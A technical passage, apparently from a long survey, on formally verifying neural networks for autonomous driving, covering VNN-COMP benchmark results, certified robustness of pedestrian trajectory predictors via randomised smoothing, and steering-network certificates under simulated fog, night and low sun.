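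A false proof is harder to catch. The organisers notice it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the answer. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. But the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all the instances for which an attack could find a counterexample, so hardly anything could have contradicted a false proof. On another benchmark, where 8 of 72 properties were false, ACT got 7 of those 8 wrong. Its 200 proofs therefore need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

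SobolBox samples the network, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if those outputs satisfy it. This does not prove the property, and the tool's developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox reported 115 properties as true without error and received the same points for them as a tool that had proved them.

Two tools can also disagree without either losing points. On a 50-instance benchmark for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN returned 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT returned 17 counterexamples each. At least one instance must therefore have both a "proof" and a "counterexample", which the competition's rule on numerical tolerance permits.

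### Parameter count is a poor guide

The results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks show how little the number of parameters reveals about difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
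| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers now do much better on the ACAS Xu benchmark than they did in 2017. It contains the ten original properties from *Reluplex*, including the one on which that verifier timed out. Three tools now settle all 186 instances, and α,β-CROWN often takes only about two seconds. Better algorithms and faster hardware both contributed.

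VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property starts from one photograph and allows certain pixels to change, from just one to all of them. The network uses convolutions, ReLU units and max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch). For images close to the original photograph, the inputs to most ReLU units probably keep the same sign, so the network's size increases memory use but adds few cases to check.

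The vision transformers have roughly 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN could neither prove nor disprove 77 of their 200 properties. Their designers had already made them easier to verify by cutting them to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replacing one kind of normalisation. The simplified networks classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. The specification lets each colour value change by at most 1/255 of its range, which is too little to see. The benchmark excludes easy instances, which explains some of the gap between these results and those for VGG-16. Much of the rest probably comes from the products and exponentials in attention. DeMo++ and other current trajectory predictors also rely on attention, so this benchmark is a better guide to them than VGG-16.

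Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLU units without changing its outputs. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances, while NeuralSAT settled 90% and PyRAT 78%.

Verification is much easier when few inputs vary. The controller benchmark is unusual because its properties must hold throughout a bounded range of states, not just near a few examples. Verifiers can handle this because each state consists of only two to six numbers. For the generated images, a network with up to 68 million parameters generates a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, including the vehicle's distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. A specification then restricts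 five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, but a proof covers only images that the first network can generate.

Proofs about object detectors exist too, but for small detectors and modest properties. The competition's version of YOLO, a widely used detector, has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties. Each property requires that, after any small change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. A detector could satisfy this and still report pedestrians who are not there.

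The logic-puzzle benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as the hardness proofs do. Four tools solved all 100 instances, although trying every assignment for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ steps. These results fit the earlier point about worst cases.

### Training networks to be provable

Since difficulty depends so much on the weights, engineers can try to train networks that are easier to verify. Certified training rewards a network for tight output limits as well as correct answers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a recent certified-training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per property. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

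Two classifiers were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with changes of up to 2/255. The wider network was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.4% against 83.5%, but it was harder to verify. α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both correct and robust on only 60.3% of the images, compared with 66.0% for the narrower network, and 14.33% of its properties timed out, compared with 6.58%.

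Training a network to withstand larger disturbances reduces its accuracy more. The two CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen trained for changes of up to 8/255 had few timeouts, about 1.3%, but they classified only 57–58% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for about 35%. A carmaker could hardly accept such low accuracy, and 8/255 is still a small change compared with rain on a lens.

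For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these properties, deliberately including many that are slow to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. Kaulen describes complete verification as a major bottleneck for progress, because a robust network is of limited use if proving its robustness takes too much computation.

### The memory limit

A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. α,β-CROWN normally keeps all of a network's weights on one GPU, along with the matrices that express each layer's limits in terms of the inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways of splitting this data between two GPUs.

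Tensor parallelism splits every large matrix between two GPUs, and each does half of the multiplication. For a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, this cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, the implementation falls back on interval bounds for some units, so the resulting bounds are much looser.

Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the weights across GPUs. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before the verifier needs it and discard it right afterwards. The bounds are identical to those computed on a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34–39% for wide networks, as long as the verifier didn't split the problem into cases.

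With branch and bound, sharding no longer saved memory. α-CROWN tunes a separate slope for each ReLU unit in each case, and these slopes take up far more memory than the weights. For a digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights, processing 4,096 cases at a time needed about 1.5 GB, with or without sharding. A vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed about 1 GB. An image classifier with about 95 MB of weights needed over 4 GB for the slopes, even though the verifier proved the property without any splitting. To verify larger networks, researchers will have to distribute the slopes or the cases across GPUs, which these experiments, all run on two GPUs, did not do.

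### The distance to a driving model

Some recent work applies verification to language models, which resemble the newest driving systems more than VGG-16 does. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that the first choice of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks, for the next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. The method approximates how the scores of the 20 leading candidates change with the input and bounds the error. Each proof covers one token after one text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, so a failed attempt may leave open whether the property holds.

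The 11-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo is roughly 80 times the size of VGG-16 and 90 times that of GPT-2. In the 32-bit format that verifiers commonly use, its weights alone would take up about 44 GB, nearly twice the memory of the GPU that most VNN-COMP teams chose. If the ratio of slope memory to weight memory were the same as in the 95 MB image classifier, the slopes would need almost 2 TB. That ratio varies widely between networks, so this is only a rough estimate.

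Parameter count is a poor guide to the difficulty of verification here too, and Alpamayo's depth may be the greater obstacle. Its image encoder, language model and ten decoder runs add up to 423 layers in sequence, compared with two or three in the competition's vision transformers. The 423 layers exclude the repeated runs of the language model that produce the reasoning text.

Closed-loop driving repeats the calculation at each time step, with the limits from one step becoming the input set for the next. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) tests this with zonotopes, which are sets with flat, symmetric sides that preserve some of the connections between variables. For ordinary networks with three layers, the enclosure stayed finite over 33 steps and ended up 4.3 times too wide. With eight layers, its median size passed a million after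 11 steps and reached about 10³⁷ after 30, although 19 of the 60 runs stayed below 1,000. For an ordinary eight-layer network, a method that works well for one step can therefore be useless for a few seconds of driving. The paper proposes networks with a special structure to avoid this problem.

### Splitting the proof into parts

Engineers might avoid verifying a whole system at once. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes assume-guarantee reasoning, which breaks a proof about a system into proofs about its components. Suppose a car must keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. One proof shows that the braking controller maintains this distance if the estimated distance is never wrong by more than half a metre. Another shows that the distance-estimating network stays within that error. Together they establish that the car keeps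 its distance, and neither requires analysing the inner workings of both components.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, software for this purpose. An engineer specifies once what the network must do, and Vehicle turns that specification into a training objective, a query for a neural network verifier, and a fact that can be used in a conventional proof about the rest of the system. This prevents the verifier from proving one statement while the system proof relies on a slightly different one.

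The 2018 paper names the choice of assumptions as the main challenge, and an end-to-end stack makes that choice harder. The parts of a stack trained as a whole may exchange long lists of learned numbers with no agreed physical meaning, and it isn't clear how to state A for those as an engineer could for a distance of half a metre. Even where the parts exchange distances and speeds, someone still has to prove A for the perception network, which requires a specification over camera images.

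### What AI-written proofs change

Ullrich and colleagues made their forecast in 2024, before AI systems could do much of the work of building verifiers and writing proofs. For example, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines known methods with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that they think may be new. It settled only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. It scored higher than the winner on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

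More than 3,000 answers without a recorded error do not prove that Vibecheck is sound. It would be safer if every verifier output a proof that a small, separate program could check, as CompCert does with the results of its unverified register heuristic. The competition's organisers name this as a long-term goal. With such a checker, it would hardly matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier. Soundness also matters for the parts of a verifier that bound individual layers, which experts still largely write by hand. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses language models to write them.

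AI systems can now write very large proofs as well. Axiom Math reported in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. By comparison, the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. The shortage of people who can write formal proofs is now a much weaker reason for pessimism than it may have been in 2024.

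AI provers might also find shorter arguments than branch and bound does. In the earlier example with 20 copies of a small network, an AI prover could detect, as a person would, that the copies are independent. No one knows whether large trained networks contain such structure. If a network does not, its shortest safety proof may be about as long as the list of cases.

No tool can prove a false property, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in more than a third of the instances it settled. For traffic signs, it refuted 36 of 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Two of the three networks nevertheless recognise over 95% of the German test signs. Another benchmark contains 50 monotonicity properties, which require an output of an ACAS Xu network to move in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools refuted all 50. An engineer who gets such a result has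 to retrain the network or accept a weaker property, and results from certified training show how much retraining can reduce accuracy.

Stating the property to be proved is also still a problem. Axiom Math's agents started from a theorem that mathematicians had already stated and proved, but nobody has an equivalent statement for safe driving from camera images. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues against deploying powerful neural networks directly and looks to verified code instead. The speaker reports that AI systems wrote verified code successfully in 27% of attempts in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and expects these rates to rise quickly. Verified code could plausibly replace a learned planner that receives positions and speeds. It is harder to see how it would replace the network that finds a cyclist in an image, because the code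 would need the same missing specification.

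## What has been proved about trajectory predictors?

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) gave an early proof about a learned predictor for highway driving. They examined several versions of a small network that takes 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. It outputs a probability distribution over the car's sideways speed and forward acceleration, so it predicts what the car itself should do next. They set out to prove that whenever there is a vehicle on the left, the mean of this distribution never has a large leftward speed.

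The team translated each network into linear constraints, with a 0-or-1 variable for whether each unit is on or off, and had a solver search for the largest sideways speed. For networks with four layers of 10 to 50 units, the solver found maxima between 0.47 and 2.11 m/s, taking from 5 seconds to 3.7 hours. With four layers of 60 units, it ran out of time looking for the maximum but proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 m/s. That is a weak limit, since a car moving sideways at 3 m/s crosses a 3.5-metre lane in little more than a second. The team trained the networks on the same data, but not all of them satisfied the safety property.

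This was a formal proof because it covered every input that describes a vehicle on the left, including situations nobody had recorded. Today's verifiers could probably handle a larger version of this network, but most research on current predictors uses other methods, which give weaker guarantees.

### What should a forecast satisfy?

Cheng and colleagues could write down their property because there is a rule that a car should not move into an occupied lane. No similar rule determines what a pedestrian will do. Someone standing at the kerb may cross or wait, and many predictors represent this by drawing random numbers, so the same past gives a different path on each run. They also take in the past positions of everyone nearby, so a scene with ten people, each with eight recorded positions of two coordinates, has 160 input numbers. In *TrajPAC*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) judged that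 the size and randomness of popular predictors make conventional verifiers very difficult to apply.

Researchers have therefore concentrated on robustness, which here means that small errors in the recorded past should not make the forecast much worse. Such errors are normal because a car estimates where people were from noisy sensor data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues built TrajPAC, a tool that can check two kinds of robustness. Label robustness compares the forecast with the path the person actually took. Pure robustness compares it with the model's forecasts from the unaltered past, so it doesn't require knowing the true path.

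In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare forecasts with the true path and distinguish two requirements. Let D be the distance between a predicted path and the true one, averaged over all predicted time steps, and let s be a threshold. Each person's recorded past may change by a total distance of up to r.

- Robustness for all possible predictions requires D ≤ s for every path the model might output, for every permitted change to the past.
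- Robustness for the optimal prediction requires D ≤ s only for the best of k predicted paths, meaning the one closest to the true path.

The best-of-k version is much easier to satisfy. If a model predicts 20 paths and only one has the pedestrian stepping into the road, the model still passes when the pedestrian steps out. But a car has to plan before it knows which of the 20 is right. The requirement on all predictions avoids this problem but penalizes any model that deliberately covers several futures. If a person might cross or wait, a good predictor should include both, and one of them will be far from what happens. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such models need a larger s.

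The thresholds are also generous. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s covers about 6 metres in the 4.8 seconds that these models predict. A forecast that the person will stand still is wrong by 3.4 metres on average, so it would count as safe at s = 4 m. At s = 2 m, a forecast with the right speed could be off by up to 34 degrees in direction and still count as safe.

### Replacing the predictor with a linear function

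TrajPAC treats the predictor as a black box. It makes many random changes to the recorded past, measures D each time, and fits a linear function to the results, with a margin wide enough to cover every sample. It then finds the largest value of this function over the box of allowed inputs, which is easy because the function is linear. If this value plus the margin is below s, TrajPAC reports the model as robust at that input. Otherwise it searches for a real counterexample, and if it finds none, it reports "unknown".

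The number of samples K has to satisfy

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1),

where T is the number of past positions and N the number of neighbours. TrajPAC can then claim, with confidence 1 − η, that the linear function misses by more than the margin on at most a fraction ε of random changes. With ε and η both at 0.01 and eight past positions, a lone pedestrian requires about 4,300 samples, and one with nine neighbours about 33,100.

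The team tested four predictors (Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MemoNet and MID) on 15 recorded paths from ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings from five scenes. They allowed each coordinate to change by up to 3 cm and set s to 1 metre for label robustness, counting only the best of 20 predictions. Of the 60 combinations of predictor and path, TrajPAC reported 25 as robust, found counterexamples for 27 and left 8 undecided. MemoNet passed on 11 of the 15 paths and AgentFormer on one. The team used fewer samples for MID because 10,000 took about 20 hours.

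The 27 counterexamples are conclusive, because anyone can run the predictor on them. The 25 positive results are weaker than proofs, because up to 1% of the possible changes may break the property. An attacker would look for those changes. However, the team ran a standard gradient-based attack on two of the predictors and found no counterexample where TrajPAC had reported robustness.

### Randomised smoothing

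Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for every input change within a certain radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the exact radius for image classifiers. TrajRS applies the same idea to trajectory predictors. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every recorded position, runs the predictor, and checks whether the result is within the threshold s. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy passes this check. The smoothed model returns "safe" if p is at least one half.

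An error in the recorded past shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, which can lower p. Cohen and colleagues show that p falls fastest if the passing inputs all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the error moves the cloud straight towards it. If a fraction p of the cloud is on the passing side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the centre. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. For p = 0.84 it is about 1. Once the error is as large as the distance to the boundary, half the cloud still passes. The certified radius is therefore

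R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For any smaller error, more than half of the noisy copies pass, regardless of which network produced the forecasts. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's depth or on whether it uses attention, but it does require running the model many times. Cohen and colleagues certified a 50-layer image classifier in 110 seconds per image, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. Ullrich and colleagues were pessimistic partly because architectures are growing, an obstacle that randomised smoothing largely avoids.

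It does so by estimating p from n samples, since nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. It then uses a lower limit on p that is wrong with probability at most α. The step from p to R is a mathematical proof, but the value of p is a statistical estimate. At α = 0.001, up to one in a thousand certificates may be wrong on average, so a certificate is not a formal proof of safety, even for the narrow property it addresses.

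### Where the radius of 0.73 comes from

If all n samples pass, the lower limit on p is α^(1/n). Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested robustness for all possible predictions with σ = 0.3 m, n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, which gives

p ≥ 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931 and R ≈ 0.3 × 2.46 ≈ 0.74 m.

They report these radii, in metres, for one pedestrian from ETH/UCY:

| Predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
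|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The difference between 0.74 and 0.73 probably comes from the choice of confidence interval. A two-sided interval gives 0.73. For σ = 3, it gives 7.29 pixels, which is the highest radius the team reports for MID on the Stanford Drone Dataset (aerial recordings of a university campus).

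So 0.73 m is the highest value the test could have returned. A predictor that was always right, whatever its input, would have scored the same, so Trajectron++ and MID might be robust to much larger errors or only to slightly larger ones. Taking 100 times as many samples would raise the ceiling only to about 1.14 m. Increasing σ would raise it in proportion, but a pedestrian walks only about half a metre between two recorded positions, and noise of 0.3 m in each coordinate already obscures much of that movement.

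The two failures at 2 m are more informative about the predictors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute such difficulties to the spread of the predictions, and suggest that larger samples may help. MemoNet failed even though TrajPAC had found it robust for the same pedestrian with a threshold of only 1 m. But TrajPAC altered each coordinate by at most 3 cm and counted only the best of 20 predictions, while TrajRS used noise ten times as large and counted nearly all of them. A claim that a predictor is "certified robust" means little unless it gives the threshold, the size of the perturbation and which predictions were counted.

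For the best-of-20 requirement, the team used 500 recorded samples, 10,000 noisy copies of each, and a 2 m threshold for ETH/UCY. The share of samples they could certify fell gradually as the radius grew, then sharply at the ceiling. Up to that point, the smoothed models did better than the originals did under attack.

Smoothing had little effect on the measured accuracy of some models. Trajectron++ had an average error of 0.29 m without smoothing and 0.26 m with noise of σ = 1 m, but MemoNet's error rose from 0.21 to 0.59 m. The accuracy figures are better than a car would get in practice, because TrajRS groups the predictions from all the noisy copies into 20 clusters, takes one representative path from each, and keeps the one closest to the true path, which a car would not know in advance.

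### What TrajRS leaves uncertified

The certificate for "all possible predictions" does not quite cover all of them. TrajRS draws 1,000 predictions from each noisy copy and passes the copy if they give enough confidence that at least 99% of the model's predictions are within s. With these settings, a copy can pass even if one of the 1,000 is not within s, so a certified model can still make a rare forecast that is badly wrong.

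The theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies still pass the check after an error of size R. It does not guarantee that the car receives a good forecast, because TrajRS separately picks a representative path to output. TrajRS checks that this path is within s for the original input, but does not prove the same about the path it would pick after an error.

The radius is easy to misread because R limits the combined error across all positions of all people in the scene, while the definition allows every person's past to change by r. In a scene with nine people, a combined radius of 0.73 m guarantees only 0.24 m for each person, or about 9 cm per position if spread evenly over eight past positions.

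A more basic restriction is that TrajRS needs the path a person actually took to determine which forecasts are safe, so engineers can compute its certificates only for recorded scenes. The certificates may help them choose between predictors, but a car cannot compute one for the pedestrian in front of it, and a certificate for one recorded scene doesn't carry over to a new scene.

### Limits that a car could compute

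In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) smooth a predictor in a way that does not require knowing the true future. They run it on copies of the measured past with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and take the median of each predicted coordinate as the forecast. If the measured past changes by at most R, each median must stay between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles of the original predictions. With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. These bounds form a box around each future position. If the measured past is within R of the real one, the box contains the forecast that the smoothed model would have made from perfect measurements.

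The method is fast enough to be practical. On a consumer graphics card, one forecast by the predictor EqMotion took 0.07 seconds, and the smoothed version with 100 noisy copies took 0.1 seconds. The team also trained a denoiser, a network that removes some of the noise before prediction. For a final error of 1.2 m, the denoiser reduced the half-diameter of the last box from 1.20 to 0.78 m.

The boxes are still large for the small errors they cover. R was 0.1 m in total, or 3.3 cm for each of nine past positions, and tracking errors in a real car are often larger. The four smoothed predictors missed the person's final position by 1.14 to 1.26 m on average, and the farthest point in the box was 2.0 to 2.27 m from it. The boxes contained at least one neighbouring pedestrian in 46–57% of the test cases, although the predicted paths led to a collision in only 8–11%. A robot that had to avoid every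 certified box could hardly move through such a crowd. These figures assume that only one person's past contains errors. When everyone's did, the half-diameter of EqMotion's last box grew from 0.99 to 1.21 m.

The method may not be overcautious, despite the size of its boxes. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports in its supplement an attack on the original EqMotion that raised its final error from 1.12 to 1.73 m while staying within the same radius. On the same data subset, the guaranteed worst case for the smoothed version was 1.87 m. The box could have been smaller only if smoothing had made the model much more stable than the original.

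The limits that Bahari and colleagues compute are also estimates, although they criticise TrajPAC for offering only a probabilistic result. Their theorem requires the exact percentiles of infinitely many noisy predictions, but their published algorithm uses the percentiles of 100 samples without a confidence interval. In the example above, the algorithm would have to use roughly the 84th of the 100 sorted values to be 99.9% sure of covering the true 69th percentile, which would make the boxes noticeably larger.

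A small box also doesn't show that a forecast is right. A model that ignored its input and predicted that everyone stands still would have a box of size zero. Bahari and colleagues acknowledge this distinction by contrasting their method with conformal prediction, which aims to cover the path the person actually takes.

### Several plausible futures

Taking a mean or median is risky when the predictor outputs several different futures. Suppose an oncoming driver may turn left in front of the car or wait for it to pass. Averaging the two produces a path on which the driver turns halfway, which matches neither possibility. Bahari and colleagues avoid this by certifying each of EqMotion's 20 predicted paths separately. They then report the path with the lowest certified error, which again requires knowing the true future.

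In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) sort the noisy predictions into clusters, such as "turns" and "waits", and smooth each cluster separately. The smoothed model picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size. For all errors up to a given radius, they prove a lower limit on the probability that the smoothed model's prediction lies in one of several boxes, one for each cluster. The probabilities in this calculation also come from samples, so the limit holds with a chosen level of confidence.

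The theorem requires the clusters to stay the same for every input within the radius. The algorithm builds them around one input. A car receives only the inaccurate measurement, so it would build its clusters around that, and they could differ from those built around the real past. The published theorem doesn't cover that case. The limit also tends to weaken as the number of clusters grows, so it is least informative for the scenes with the most possible outcomes.

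The team tested the method on 200 recorded situations from a driving simulator, in which a human driver decides whether to turn left in front of an oncoming car. They let the oncoming car proceed if the smoothed predictor gave more than a 95% probability that the driver would wait, and counted the decision as risky if the driver turned. Decisions were risky in 16.5% of cases when they averaged the predictions after removing outliers, in 7.5% with a plain average, and in 2.5% with clusters. Part of the improvement comes from greater caution, which this measure rewards, as a car that never proceeded would have scored zero.

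The remaining 2.5% are five cases in which the driver turned although the model had predicted with near certainty that they would wait. A certificate could not have ruled these out, because it limits only how much the forecast changes when the measurements are slightly wrong, not what the driver does.

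## What has been proved about end-to-end driving networks?

The desired behavior of a network that steers a car is easier to specify than that of one that forecasts what pedestrians will do, because the car should stay in its lane in fog as well as in sunshine. But a proof also has to cover a set of camera images, which is hard to define. A set defined by how far each pixel may change includes many images that no camera could take. If it is large enough to include a night-time view, it includes so many other images that we would learn little about driving at night from a limit on the steering across the whole set. Ghalan and colleagues avoided this problem for small steering networks.

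### Steering in fog and darkness

The team worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained a "teacher" network to imitate a conventional path-following controller, then trained two "student" networks to imitate the teacher. They verified only the students. One student learned from clear-weather images alone, and the other from a mix of clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

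Each student has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The two highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units. The two arterial students have 50,944 and 101,888 because they needed larger images to drive acceptably. The largest student has nearly as many units as its teacher (about 107,000) but five layers instead of nine. The team preferred wide networks to deep ones because extra depth made the verifier's limits 2.3 to 3.7 times wider for the same number of units.

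To describe fog, they rendered the same view twice from exactly the same camera position, once clear and once foggy, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the fog is at full strength. The verifier then handles one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of independent pixels. Night and low sun work the same way. The team left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element, which two fixed images cannot represent.

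They first tried a standard formula for fog, which produced images that resembled the simulator's fog reasonably well. But the network reacted to them far more strongly than to the simulator's fog, so artificial images that look right can still be poor substitutes when testing a driving network.

### From a lane margin to a steering limit

The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side. To turn this into a steering limit, suppose the steering is wrong by a small constant angle Δδ. At speed v, a car with wheelbase L turns away from its lane at a rate of about vΔδ/L. After t seconds its heading is off by vΔδt/L, and it drifts sideways at v times that angle. Over T seconds the drift adds up to

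y = v²T²Δδ/(2L).

The car drives at 8.94 m/s (20 mph) and has a wheelbase of 3.005 m. The team set T, the time for which an error persists, to 1.85 seconds. A steering error of 0.0147 radians (0.84 degrees) lasting that long moves the car sideways by the full 0.668 m available. The networks express steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The team applied this limit to the average steering deviation over a whole lap. Applying it to the worst single image would have rejected networks that drive well. They took a recorded position every 1.6 seconds along the route, 133 in all on the arterial, and measured how far the disturbance moved the steering from its value on the clear image. A network is certified if the average deviation stays within ±0.0120 even when the strength s takes a different value at every position.

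The team used the CROWN verifier, and split the range of s into 16 intervals and bounded each separately to get tighter bounds. With only four intervals, one bound exceeded the tolerance by 7%. Each case took a few minutes to verify on one GPU, about as long as driving it in the simulator.

Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive. But finding the worst combination would take only 1,330 runs of the network, because the average is a sum of separate terms and the worst combination therefore consists of the worst strength at each position. The proof has the advantage of also covering every strength between those ten.

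### Certificates compared with driving

The team tested each network for three laps in each condition, with the disturbance at full strength. The table shows the greatest distance from the lane centre, which must not exceed 0.668 m, and whether the network received a certificate. It omits clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
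| Highway, clear only | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

On the highway, all six verdicts matched the driving. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose the criterion on the highway and fitted the 1.85 seconds to the steering bias at which cars there began to leave their lane. But the team reports that the highway verdicts would stay the same across a range of T values in which the largest is 1.7 times the smallest.

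The arterial is a better test because the team reused the criterion and the constant unchanged. Four of the six verdicts matched the driving results. In the other two, the verifier did not certify the mixed-trained network in fog or at night, although the network had driven cleanly in both. No sound verifier could have certified either case, however tight its limits, because the team found actual sequences of strengths for which the average deviation reached 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night.

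Whether such sequences matter on a road depends on the disturbance. Fog comes in patches, but a car does not pass from night into daylight and back within a few dozen metres. No constant strength along the whole route broke the tolerance in either case, so both might have received certificates if the specification had required the strength to change gradually.

The distances from the lane centre also fit the verdicts for the arterial road poorly. The mixed-trained network received a certificate for low sun, where it used the entire margin, but was refused one for night, where it used less than half.

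### Failures between the tested strengths

On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average deviation in full-strength fog was 0.69 times the tolerance, so it would have passed a check of that condition alone. At s = 0.41, however, the deviation was 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. A medium-strength disturbance can therefore shift a network's steering more than a strong one, and a verifier can find this without anyone driving the car.

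Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate peaks to explain why the network left its lane on every lap in both conditions. But the laps were driven at full strength, where the average deviations were within the tolerance. Something else must have made the car leave its lane, perhaps large errors at a few bends that the average concealed. The refusals were correct, since the network did fail, but the peaks they were based on probably didn't cause the failures.

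The value of 1.01 is also too close to the limit to be strong evidence. The tolerance depends on the square of the fitted time, so the same deviation would have been acceptable if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85. The low-sun peak of 1.87 is much more robust.

It is also unclear how closely the blended images resemble real conditions. In a blend with s = 0.41, every object keeps at least 59% of its contrast, however far away it is, but even thin real fog hides objects that are far enough away. Driving the car at intermediate strengths could show whether the predicted failures occur, but the team has not yet done this.

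### What the certificates leave open

The proof limits the average change in steering over a set of recorded and blended images. Concluding from this that the car stays in its lane relies on the simple drift formula and the fitted time. An average over a lap can hide a dangerous error. If the steering were wrong by five times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions on the arterial and perfect at the other 131, the average would be 10/133, or about 0.08 times the tolerance, and the network would still be certified. Yet by the drift formula, an error of that size lasting 1.85 seconds would carry the car more than 3 m sideways. In the average, errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on another.

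A real network might correct the drift, which is why the worst single image was too strict a test. But the proof doesn't cover that correction. Once fog causes the car to drift 30 cm off its recorded course, the camera films the road from a new position, and that image is not in the verified set. The closed-loop behavior is therefore unproved. A certificate also doesn't show that the network steers well in clear weather, because the calculation only measures deviations from the network's own clear-weather output.

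The task is also much narrower than driving. The networks only steer, using one camera, while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph even on the highway. If the speed were 60 mph and T stayed the same, the steering tolerance would shrink to one ninth of its value, about 0.0013. On the arterial, the conventional controller drove through both intersections, and the team excluded those intersections from every measurement.

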